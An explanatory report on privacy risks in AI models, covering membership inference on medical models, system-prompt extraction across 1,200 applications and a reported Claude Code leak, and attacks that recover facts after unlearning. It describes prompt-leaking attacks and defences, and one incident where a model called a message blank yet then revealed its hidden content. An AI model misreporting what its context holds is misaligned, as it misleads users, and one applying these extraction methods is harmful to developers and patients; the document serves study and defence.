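Membership inference may not harm patients at all, since the intruder must already have the record. Ghassemi, one of the researchers behind *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), asks in MIT News why anyone with that much protected data would need to attack a model for more. The paper argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training data had no names in it. It recommends finding out which pieces of information are enough to reveal membership, because a test that needed much less than the full record would be far more worrying.

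The objection is weaker if the record reveals little by itself but its presence in the training data reveals something sensitive. For example, a routine blood test does not identify a patient as having cancer. But if someone shows that a hospital used that test to train a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, the patient very probably has or had cancer. In Imperial College London's account of the research behind this example, Ntumba quotes the computer scientist Ben Glocker as saying that membership may reveal little if the model was trained on data from a broad population.

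The example comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a paper in *Nature* by Knolle, Menten, Jungmann and colleagues. The study made the news in June 2026, and the Technical University of Munich described it in a release, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). The researchers attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and one of 377,110 chest X-rays. They compared the target model's confidence about a patient's data with that of a model that had never seen the data. An attacker would need access to the target model, the patient's data and the means to run comparable models.

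Earlier studies had found such attacks no better than chance on average. The new study also found that the attacks failed for a large proportion of patients, but that they could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Patients from groups with few members in the data were more likely to be linked this way, and larger models put more people at high risk. TUM gives the hypothetical case of a cancer survivor who let researchers use her data and years later pays more for insurance because an insurer has learned of it.

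These were mostly models that classify scans, signals or records, so the near-certain results do not apply directly to a clinic's chat assistant. The evidence on models that process clinical text is thinner. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) reports limited but measurable leakage in preliminary work. *De-identification is not enough* describes a test that reached an AUC of 0.79 on a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, even though the notes no longer identified the patients. The test still works without names because the tester compares the whole note. Shortening the training notes lowered the AUC to 0.76 but also made the model worse at assigning codes.

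*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that hospitals often train models on data from few patients, which tends to increase memorisation and makes training records easier to detect. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, however, the AUC was highest for training sets of about a million texts and lower for both much smaller and much larger ones.

### Why an average can hide the people most at risk

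Suppose a test identifies 1% of members with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

which a benchmark with a margin of error of 0.013 could not distinguish from guessing. In a dataset of 20,000 patients, that test would expose 200 people. The TPR at a low FPR gives a better warning. At an FPR of 0.1%, the test would catch about 1.1% of members, eleven times as many as chance. But even this figure is a total for the whole group, and a patient deciding whether to share data would want to know her own risk.

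Unusual patients are more exposed because they change the model more. A model can learn to read a typical chest X-ray from thousands of others, so it behaves much the same with or without any one of them. If only one patient in the data has a rare spinal deformity, the model's confidence about that X-ray may depend heavily on having seen it. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cited work showing that some records can be at high risk even when the average risk is low. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, notes that group size partly explains why some groups appear so often among the most exposed patients. Being rare in the data therefore seems to matter in addition to any medical differences between groups.

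A hospital should therefore measure each patient's risk before it releases a model, as Knolle's team recommends. Removing the most exposed patients from the data would be a poor remedy, because the model would learn even less about people like them.

Differential privacy protects unusual patients as well as typical ones, because its limit applies to every record. Applied to a membership test, the definition gives

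TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% can detect that a patient's record was in the training data at most about 0.74% of the time, however rare the patient's condition. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that a model can have such a guarantee and maintain its diagnostic accuracy. But Ertan and colleagues say that differential privacy usually makes language models noticeably less useful and is hard to apply at large scale. Few hospitals or clinics have adopted it, according to Physics World.

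## Recovering system prompts and other hidden context

Differential privacy and deduplication protect training data but not a system prompt, because the software gives the prompt to the model in every conversation. Even if the clinic's supplier protected every letter in the training data, a patient could still get the assistant to repeat the supplier's rules for urgent appointments.

### Why the instructions show

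A model can follow an instruction only if the instruction is in the text it processes. Developers label this text as a system message, a tool description or a retrieved document, and the labels can affect how much authority the model gives it. Unlike a database's access rules, the labels can't stop a user from reading the text. Eric (2026) explains in *Hidden Context Exposure*, published on a Taiwanese site for software developers, that no label can make a model unable to repeat a sentence it can use.

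Eric tested this on the open-weight model Gemma 4 with an invented policy containing three facts. He placed the policy in the system prompt, in a block labelled as developer instructions, in a retrieved document or in a tool description. The model revealed none of the policy in response to twenty ordinary requests. When asked for the policy itself, it revealed at least two of the three facts in 19 of 20 attempts. He tried each position only five times, which is too few to tell whether one is safer than another.

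Many developers add an order not to reveal the prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked inside three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find out why such orders fail. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the next step. It first computes a match score for each earlier token i:

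sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here q is a list of numbers computed at the current position, kᵢ is a list computed from token i, and d is the length of each list. The model then turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities.

The researchers compared A_def, the average weight on the order to keep the prompt secret, with A_adv, the average weight on the attacker's request:

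defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed, even at the first token of the reply. The match scores differed only slightly, but the exponential magnifies small gaps. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The lower ratio fits the idea that the attacker's request draws attention away from the order, although a correlation between attention and leaking does not prove that one causes the other.

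A model that never repeats its instructions can still reveal them through what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and chose the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the second copy had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word without a list of options.

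| Model | Right choice when the writer was told not to reveal the word | Right choice when the writer was told to avoid everything associated with it | Words named outright, out of 30 (writer told not to reveal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 |
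| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 |

Under the stricter order, most readers guessed wrong far more often than chance. One writer, told to avoid everything to do with "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast, so the reader thought the story was about something else. Someone who knows about this habit can reverse the guess. The stricter order did make it much harder to name the word outright. Readers did so in only 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 before.

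Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4. Two other models that read its stories were right 43% and 50% of the time, so an outsider would struggle to use any signal in them. Choosing between two stories also requires the reader to have a candidate word in mind, which an auditor with a specific suspicion would have but a casual user would not.

Leakage depended heavily on the kind of writing. Jokes of about a dozen words revealed nothing, partly because several models produced the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays revealed the secret word only for Llama 4. An assistant that confirms appointments in one line therefore has less text in which to leak a secret than one that writes reports. Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the secret was readable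 84% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, so developers can't count on larger models to solve the problem.

Telling the model to focus on a different word helped somewhat. With Llama 4, readers' success at identifying the real secret fell to 51%, but they now identified the decoy 71% of the time.

### Twelve hundred applications

Holtzman and West's secrets were single words, whereas Yang and colleagues measured how often whole prompts leak from products in public use. In a June 2026 study, they tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and services run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that covered different subjects and levels of popularity, and sent them requests that security communities had already published.

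In all, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% depending on the platform. These figures are for applications built on the platforms, not for the companies' own main assistants.

The researchers had no original prompts to compare with the output. Where they could find a developer's contact details, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if largely the same content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers independently judged it genuine. A model that invents the same outline every time could meet these criteria, so the total may include some prompts that are only partly real.

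Every leaked prompt contained the application's main rules, in enough detail for a competitor to copy what it does. Some contained more:

| Also in the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| How the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, phone number, address or similar details | 2.9% |
| Credentials, such as the key to a paid service | 1.6% |
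| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% comes to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the key could use the service at the developer's expense.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such instructions offer little protection. They are probably right, but the percentage alone can't show this, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had the same instructions in their hidden prompts.

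Better evidence comes from a controlled test in *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four leading models a known system prompt and scored how closely the extracted text matched it in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.719 with no protection and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, though for Claude Opus 4.5 the instruction slightly raised the score. A long description of known attacks and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.587, which still leaves an attacker with much of the content.

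All six platforms acknowledged Yang's reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave rewards for some of them. The other four assigned no rating. OpenAI's public policy is that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty programme, because they can't be fixed one at a time.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model with no system prompt can still produce a convincing one, because its training data may include published prompts and it can describe how it usually behaves. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell a recovered prompt from an invented one. The most common way is to ask repeatedly and check whether the answers agree.

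Zheng and colleagues relied on this in January 2026, when they used software agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out its own steps) to question 41 commercially available models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared two answers a and b by

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They averaged the similarity between answers to the same kind of request and between answers to different kinds. All 41 models reached an average of at least 0.7, which they counted as a success.

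The 100% success rate thus means that each model's answers agreed with one another, which does not guarantee that they were true. Only one model, Grok, returned actual prompt text. Another 29% gave detailed, specific rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and general commitments to being helpful and avoiding harm. Eleven models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never gave the right one, no matter how the agent asked.

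Some of the models may have had no system prompt to extract. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs, and Anthropic states that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to its API. The text Claude returned may therefore have described habits from training more than instructions in its context.

Comparing a recovered prompt with a known text is a much stronger check. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the version that Zheng's agent recovered scored 0.89 against it. The recovered prompt for one component of Claude Code scored 0.94 against a prompt that other people had taken directly from the software's files. For two programming tools with public source code, the scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. These scores need a baseline, like the one Garg proposes for probes, because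 most system prompts cover similar topics and two unrelated ones may also score well above zero.

In tests with a known prompt, the agreement between answers had a correlation of 0.94 with their similarity to the real text. This supports using agreement to judge accuracy when a prompt certainly exists, but gives less support for using it when a model may have none.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a match. When Eric searched the replies for the exact code in his invented policy, he found it in 10 of 20. In nine others, the model had put backslashes before the underscores, so the search missed a code that a reader would have recognised. An exact search suits a password or a planted credential, which a model is very unlikely to guess, but somebody has to read the replies for meaning when the hidden text is a policy.

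### The Fable 5.2 text

These checks matter for a leak reported in November 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Four days later, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that Anthropic had published a system prompt of 31,881 characters, while a hacker had posted a text of 953,659 characters on the day of release. The article mentions no confirmation from Anthropic that the longer text is genuine or complete.

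The report presents the longer text as thirty times the size of the official one and treats the difference as material that Anthropic held back. Its own breakdown makes the comparison less dramatic:

| Part of the posted text | Approximate length in characters |
|---|---|
| Rules on behaviour, memory and safety | 196,000 |
| Descriptions of 128 tools | 330,000 |
| 44 manuals for particular tasks | 428,000 |

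The rules alone are about six times as long as the published prompt. The two texts also seem to belong to different products. The hacker reportedly got the long one from Claude Code, but Anthropic's published prompts cover its chat website and mobile apps. Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that they do not cover Claude Code.

The text's size is a reason to doubt that it is a single prompt. At roughly four characters per token, it is about 240,000 tokens long. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens, sending it once would cost a customer about $1.90, before any discount for reusing text. The prompt that Zheng's team recovered from an earlier version of Claude Code was only 6,973 tokens long. Anthropic has also said it cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% because its Fable 5 models work better with a shorter one,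 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

A more likely explanation is that the file collects material the software loads only when a task needs it. The manuals reportedly include one for booking a restaurant by telephone and one for renewing a prescription, which a programming session would rarely need. The text could be genuine even if the model doesn't receive it at the start of a conversation.

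The previous version had prompted a similar story. In September, 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) compared about 27,000 published characters with 275,000 that the same hacker had posted. It listed a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog among the secrets, but Willison had found that rule, with Sonic as an example, in the prompt Anthropic published. The overlap shows that some of the posted text was real, but not that the rest was, because anyone forging a longer prompt would start by copying the official one.

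The November report also describes an incident much like Holtzman and West's experiment. The hacker hid a remark about liking turtles in a settings field of the message that users don't normally see. Claude twice replied that the message was blank, but when the hacker asked it to guess his favourite animal, it answered "turtle".

### Publish or protect

Hidden instructions can affect people who have no other way to learn about them. The Fable 5.2 text reportedly includes a statement that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise code for AI chips. If that is accurate, a company paying for such work would want to know. A bank's customers would also want to know if a model had been instructed to steer them towards one product.

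Published prompts already allow some scrutiny. Willison found that Anthropic had added a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and he doubts that this was a coincidence. He also had another company's model summarise the changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its list included the removal of rules against inviting users to keep talking and against repeatedly telling them that Claude is available. Because Anthropic keeps old versions of its prompts online next to the new ones, anyone concerned about people becoming dependent on chatbots can ask why those rules were removed.

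Unofficial copies serve the same purpose. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses one to trace how the instructions change to suit a new model's quirks and new product decisions. But if part of a copy is invented, readers can infer decisions from it that the company never made. Officially published prompts are better evidence, even though the company chooses which parts to include.

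Businesses have commercial and security reasons to keep system prompts secret. Yang and colleagues call the system prompt a critical form of intellectual property, and their results show how easily a rival could use it to copy an application. This does not establish whether a prompt is legally a trade secret. Companies also fear that a leak will expose their safeguards. Zheng and colleagues describe extraction as reconnaissance because a prompt can reveal when a model refuses, what exceptions it makes and which tools it can use.

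Yang's team cites a vulnerability in the programming tool Windsurf. Attackers could use information in the prompt to reach a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. Keeping the prompt secret might have delayed such an attack, but the poorly protected tool would still have been unsafe.

A company can publish much of what the public has an interest in, such as its rules on medical advice, political topics or advertising, without revealing what an attacker needs most, such as keys or tool details. The clinic's urgent-appointment rules are a harder case. A patient who has waited a week has a fair claim to know how the assistant ranked her, but the same sentences that explain her ranking would show other patients which symptoms to exaggerate.

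### Hiding the wording, and assuming it will leak

Yang and colleagues also compared seven defences, using 50 real-world prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary requests. Another language model scored how much of the prompt leaked and how useful the ordinary replies were, both from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
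|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (four versions) | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks replies for signs of a leak | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt's words with learned numbers | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec, which also replaces the words with learned numbers | 1.1 | 4.4 |

PromptKeeper did much better on the other two models, but their replies also became less useful. It relies on harmless replies being statistically similar, but real applications produce varied ones, so it raises false alarms. Learned numbers protect the prompt well because they contain no readable text for the model to repeat. They are less useful because developers train them on examples of correct behavior, and no set of examples covers everything a long prompt specifies.

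AREA, a method developed by Yang and colleagues, keeps the readable prompt and adds a short sequence of learned numbers after the instruction not to disclose it, so that the model gives that instruction more attention. They report that AREA protects prompts about as well as PromptObfuscation and SysVec, with usefulness more than 33% higher on average. They tested it on models far smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants.

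ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the original prompt with a substitute that makes the model do the same job but is of little use to anyone who extracts it. In their tests it protected 94.7% of prompts, compared with 42.8% for the next-best defence. Yang's comparison did not include ProxyPrompt, so its results can't be ranked against Yang's. The substitute hides only the prompt's wording. If it works as well as the original, it still determines how the assistant treats people, and a patient user could work out some of the rules by trying different requests.

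Security guidance now assumes that hidden text will come out. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a new list for language-model applications, usually called OWASP (2026). The 2025 list had an entry called "system prompt leakage". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new list renames it "hidden context exposure", extends it to any hidden operational text and moves it from seventh place to eighth. The wider category fits Eric's results, since his invented policy was recovered from documents and tool descriptions as well as system prompts.

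*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security-training company SecureFlag, advises developers to keep passwords, keys and connection details out of anything the model reads. It also says that software outside the model should decide who may do what, and that each task should get only the tools it needs. The guide rates the severity of a leak by what the developer put in the text. A leaked prompt with no secrets or security rules is merely informative to an attacker, while one with a working password is potentially critical.

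For the clinic, this means keeping the appointment system's password in ordinary software, which looks up free slots for the assistant and checks whose records the user is allowed to see. A patient who extracts the whole prompt could then read the rules for urgent appointments but couldn't open anyone else's file. Some of those rules have to stay in the prompt because the assistant needs them to choose what to ask a patient who reports dizziness.

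## Checking that deleted data is gone

A supplier can rewrite a leaking prompt in an afternoon, but removing a letter from a model's weights is much harder. If the patient with the HIV diagnosis asks the clinic to delete her letter, the clinic can erase the file, but its assistant may still be able to complete the letter's text.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. To check whether it worked, a tester has to try to recover the data. If the tester succeeds, they have read private data, such as a patient's letter. A failed attempt doesn't prove the data is gone, because the tester may have used the wrong method.

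### What counts as gone

An unlearning method starts from two sets of data, a forget set that the model should lose and a retain set that it should keep. Ideally, the unlearned model matches one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers compare against a retrained model because a model can answer some questions about data it never saw.

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) looks at the 40 questions about two of them. A model trained on all the data answered 23 of these exactly as in its training data. A model retrained without the data about these two authors could still answer the first two of those 23 questions. It first failed at the third, which asks what jobs an author's parents had.

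Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition for facts that nobody could guess. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For the patient, this means that if her test had been negative, the final weights would not be predictably different. A model that has only learned to refuse the question fails this definition. Its weights still depend on the answer, and someone may find another route to it.

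Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so testers look at behaviour instead, which can mislead them. The computer scientist Shi Zenglin gives an example in an interview, *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026). His team applied an existing unlearning method to a model, then asked it which city a person lived in. The model repeated one word over and over, and it gave the same word when asked about hair colour in a photograph. It would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaks, so the team's own benchmark, built on 1,000 invented people, also scores whether answers make sense.

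A model that answers with nonsense may also still hold the information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about postcodes with gibberish and scored 100% for forgetting. A method that read the relevant logits recovered 97% of the postcodes.

The result also depends on whether the test checks for wording or facts. On a benchmark of news articles in *Forget What Comes Next*, a method called PINT reduced word-for-word copying to the retrained model's level and kept 91% of the original model's usefulness. On questions about the articles, every method that reached the retrained model's level lost at least a third of that usefulness. An assistant could therefore stop reciting the patient's letter and still reveal her diagnosis.

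### Giving the tester some of the deleted facts

Deeb and Roger's test distinguishes facts that are still hidden in a model from facts that have been removed. They divided each collection of facts into five parts of 157 and unlearned all five. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on four parts (628 facts) and asked it multiple-choice questions about the fifth. The facts were largely unrelated, so that learning when one event happened, for example, would not teach the model when another did. If the model could again answer questions about the fifth part correctly, those facts must still have been in its weights.

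They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

on the fifth part, after giving both models the same fine-tuning. For facts from pre-training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested. The ratio slightly flatters recovery, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, a model with nothing left would still have a recovery rate of about 31%. But 88% is far above that.

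The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for one method but below 35% for the other two, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. This is mildly encouraging for the clinic, whose assistant learned the letters through fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from a single set of birthdays.

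Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find facts they knew were there. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then tried to make it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. But they do not treat a failed recovery as proof of removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

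The test is awkward to use for a real deletion request because the clinic would have to train the model on letters from other patients who had also asked for deletion. It would also have to keep the woman's letter, or at least its key facts, to tell whether the answers were right.

### Asking in other ways

Black-box tests don't require any retraining. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes one, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the full study. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on TOFU, used each of four methods to make it unlearn two authors, and asked it the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles. A second model wrote the requests and reworded those that failed. A third scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how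 much of the correct answer it contained, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Unlearning method | Similarity to a retrained model on ordinary questions (higher is better) | Answers counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None | – | 87.5% |

Unlearning reduced the leak rate by at most 15 percentage points. The method that looked almost perfect on ordinary questions did little better than the others, which is good evidence that ordinary questions are too easy a test.

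The percentages probably overstate how much came back, because some answers are easy to guess and the study gives no leak rate for a model that never saw the two authors. Its main example is the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. The automatic scoring was also unreliable. A person who checked ten answers agreed with it on seven. One of the other three answers scored 0.739 even though it gave the wrong jobs for the author's parents. Gupta and colleagues call the measure useful but imperfect, and say the results may not hold for larger models or real personal data.

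Indirect questions are another way around unlearning. A model that no longer names someone's country of citizenship may still correctly name the continent. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of indirect question on three models and six unlearning methods. They scored forgetting as

forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

so that 100% means the model gets nothing right any more. These are some of the results:

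| Model and unlearning method | Direct question | Following a chain of facts | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, PALU | 61.9% | 47.9% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |

In 62 of the study's 108 comparisons, the model seemed to have forgotten less when asked indirectly. The last row shows that the opposite also happens, so a tester can't rely on any single kind of question. A correct indirect answer may reveal less than the deleted fact. For example, the answer "Europe" doesn't reveal "France". A question that rules out alternatives also makes the right answer easier to guess.

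Sometimes the model can work out the deleted fact from related facts it still knows. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten they are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. The researchers search the model for such supporting facts and unlearn the smallest set that breaks every chain of inference they find, favoring facts the model holds less confidently. In their tests, this made forgetting much deeper than removing the target fact alone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that even weakly held related facts can undermine unlearning.

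In the clinic, the supporting facts could be a list of HIV medicines in another letter, or a remark in a letter about the patient's husband. The husband may not have asked for anything to be deleted, and the assistant might need the information to advise him properly.

### Looking for what remains

White-box tests can find knowledge that questions miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14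 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

In a few of these models, the researchers reset a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons, the network's small computing units, to how they had worked before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers, which were about hacking, then ranked first again. Unlearning could hide a patient's diagnosis in the same way.

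Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked whether an auditor could forecast recovery without attempting it. Their measure refines the logit lens by first estimating what the later layers would usually do to a middle layer's activation, and only then scoring the tokens. The questions pointed to a forgotten author without giving the author's name. Where the reply left the name out too, the researchers checked whether any part of it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. If A is the share of questions for which it was, then

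remaining access = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / (A_original − A_retrained)

The score is 0 for a model never trained on facts about the author and 1 for the model before unlearning. The main version of the measure checks only for names, so an auditor can use it without reading the deleted facts.

The team applied it to 398 public models that other researchers had unlearned on TOFU with eight methods. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access to the forgotten facts than the retrained model did. The team then fine-tuned some of these models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested the models on facts about the others, much as Deeb and Roger had done. They gave the retrained model the same fine-tuning and subtracted the facts it appeared to recover, since those could not have been hidden in its weights.

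Models with more remaining access recovered more facts (a correlation of +0.35) and needed fewer training steps to do so (−0.70). But the measure could not predict which facts would return. Its AUC for single facts was 0.504, about the same as chance, and the best of the other predictors reached only 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. In their account, fine-tuning on a few facts reopens the route, and which facts then return depends mostly on the fine-tuning.

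This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify deletion without reading private data. The measure can help a developer choose between two unlearned models, but it can't show whether the patient's diagnosis is gone. Suppose a model has unlearned 1,000 facts about different people but would reveal 25 of them under attack. An auditor might correctly rate that model as safer than most and still be unable to identify the 25 people. Even for whole models, the forecast is weak among those that had already passed the standard forgetting test, where developers would need it most. Its correlation with recovery in that group was only +0.18.

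Developers also can't rely on training models to score well on the measure, because this can hide facts from the audit without removing them. When the team tried it, remaining access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back rose from 28.3% to 38.7%.

Some models did resist. With certain settings, two common methods produced models that gave back 2.5% and 0% of the facts, but with other settings, the same methods produced models that gave back 80% and 69.5%. A developer who reports only which method it used therefore tells a patient very little about whether their data is gone.

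Newer methods are also improving. In the hardest test in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), the recovery score was 38.4% for the new method and 53.6% for an older one. In TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, Keivan Rezaei, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, says his team's method makes precise removal possible. This claim needs to be tested against people who know how the method works and can change the weights. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard benchmark includes such a test yet.

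### When the test itself misleads

A recovery test can also make deletion look worse than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell what the model already held. This is a particular risk when software keeps adjusting the input until the right answer appears, because the adjusted input may contain the answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that one test of this kind, which replaces words in the input with learned numbers, is unreliable.

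Fine-tuning can also mislead by partly repairing a model that unlearning had broken, which can look like recovery of the deleted data. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports one such case. Comparing the model with a retrained one, as Song and colleagues did, deals with much of the first problem. It also helps to check whether the model has improved at unrelated tasks.

Despite these objections, the ordinary tests are still unreliable. On three of the four models in the TRIAGE study, the unlearning methods that looked best before fine-tuning allowed the most forgotten knowledge to return afterward. One of them reduced a model's accuracy on the forget set almost to chance, but fine-tuning then raised it by 28 percentage points.

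Unlearning can draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies whom a model was made to forget, then reconstructs the questions about them that the developer targeted. On three benchmarks, the attack recovered between 86% and 95% of those questions, though it also produced some false ones. The questions reveal less than the answers would, but if they show that a clinic made its model forget one woman's HIV treatment, an outsider can guess that she has HIV.

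### Removal, suppression and retraining

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use the word "unlearning" for two aims. One is to remove particular information from a model, such as one person's data or copyrighted pictures of Spiderman in the training set. The other is to keep certain content out of the model's output, such as anything that closely resembles that person's data or reflects the idea of Spiderman. Each aim has its own difficulties, and the researchers conclude that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what a model does.

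The patient might want removal or suppression. If she objects to the clinic keeping her data in any form, an assistant that only refuses to discuss her doesn't help. If she mainly wants to stop her brother from finding out, reliable refusals might be enough, as long as he can't download the weights and fine-tune the refusals away. Removal alone might not stop him, because the assistant could infer the diagnosis from her husband's letter. Testers therefore need to know which aim they are checking. A leak shows that suppression has failed, but it shows that removal has failed only if the model could not have produced the answer without her letter.

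The clinic could test either aim without exposing her by using invented patients. It could mix their letters into the training data, unlearn some of them together with hers, and try to recover only the invented ones. If testers recovered none of 200, they could be 95% confident that the rate for similar letters was below about 1.5%. That limit applies to the group, not to any one letter, and it assumes that the letters leak independently. Her letter may also differ from the invented ones, because a real patient appears in bills, referrals and other people's letters, while an invented one usually appears only where the researchers put them. The birthday results also suggest that facts added for a test may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training.

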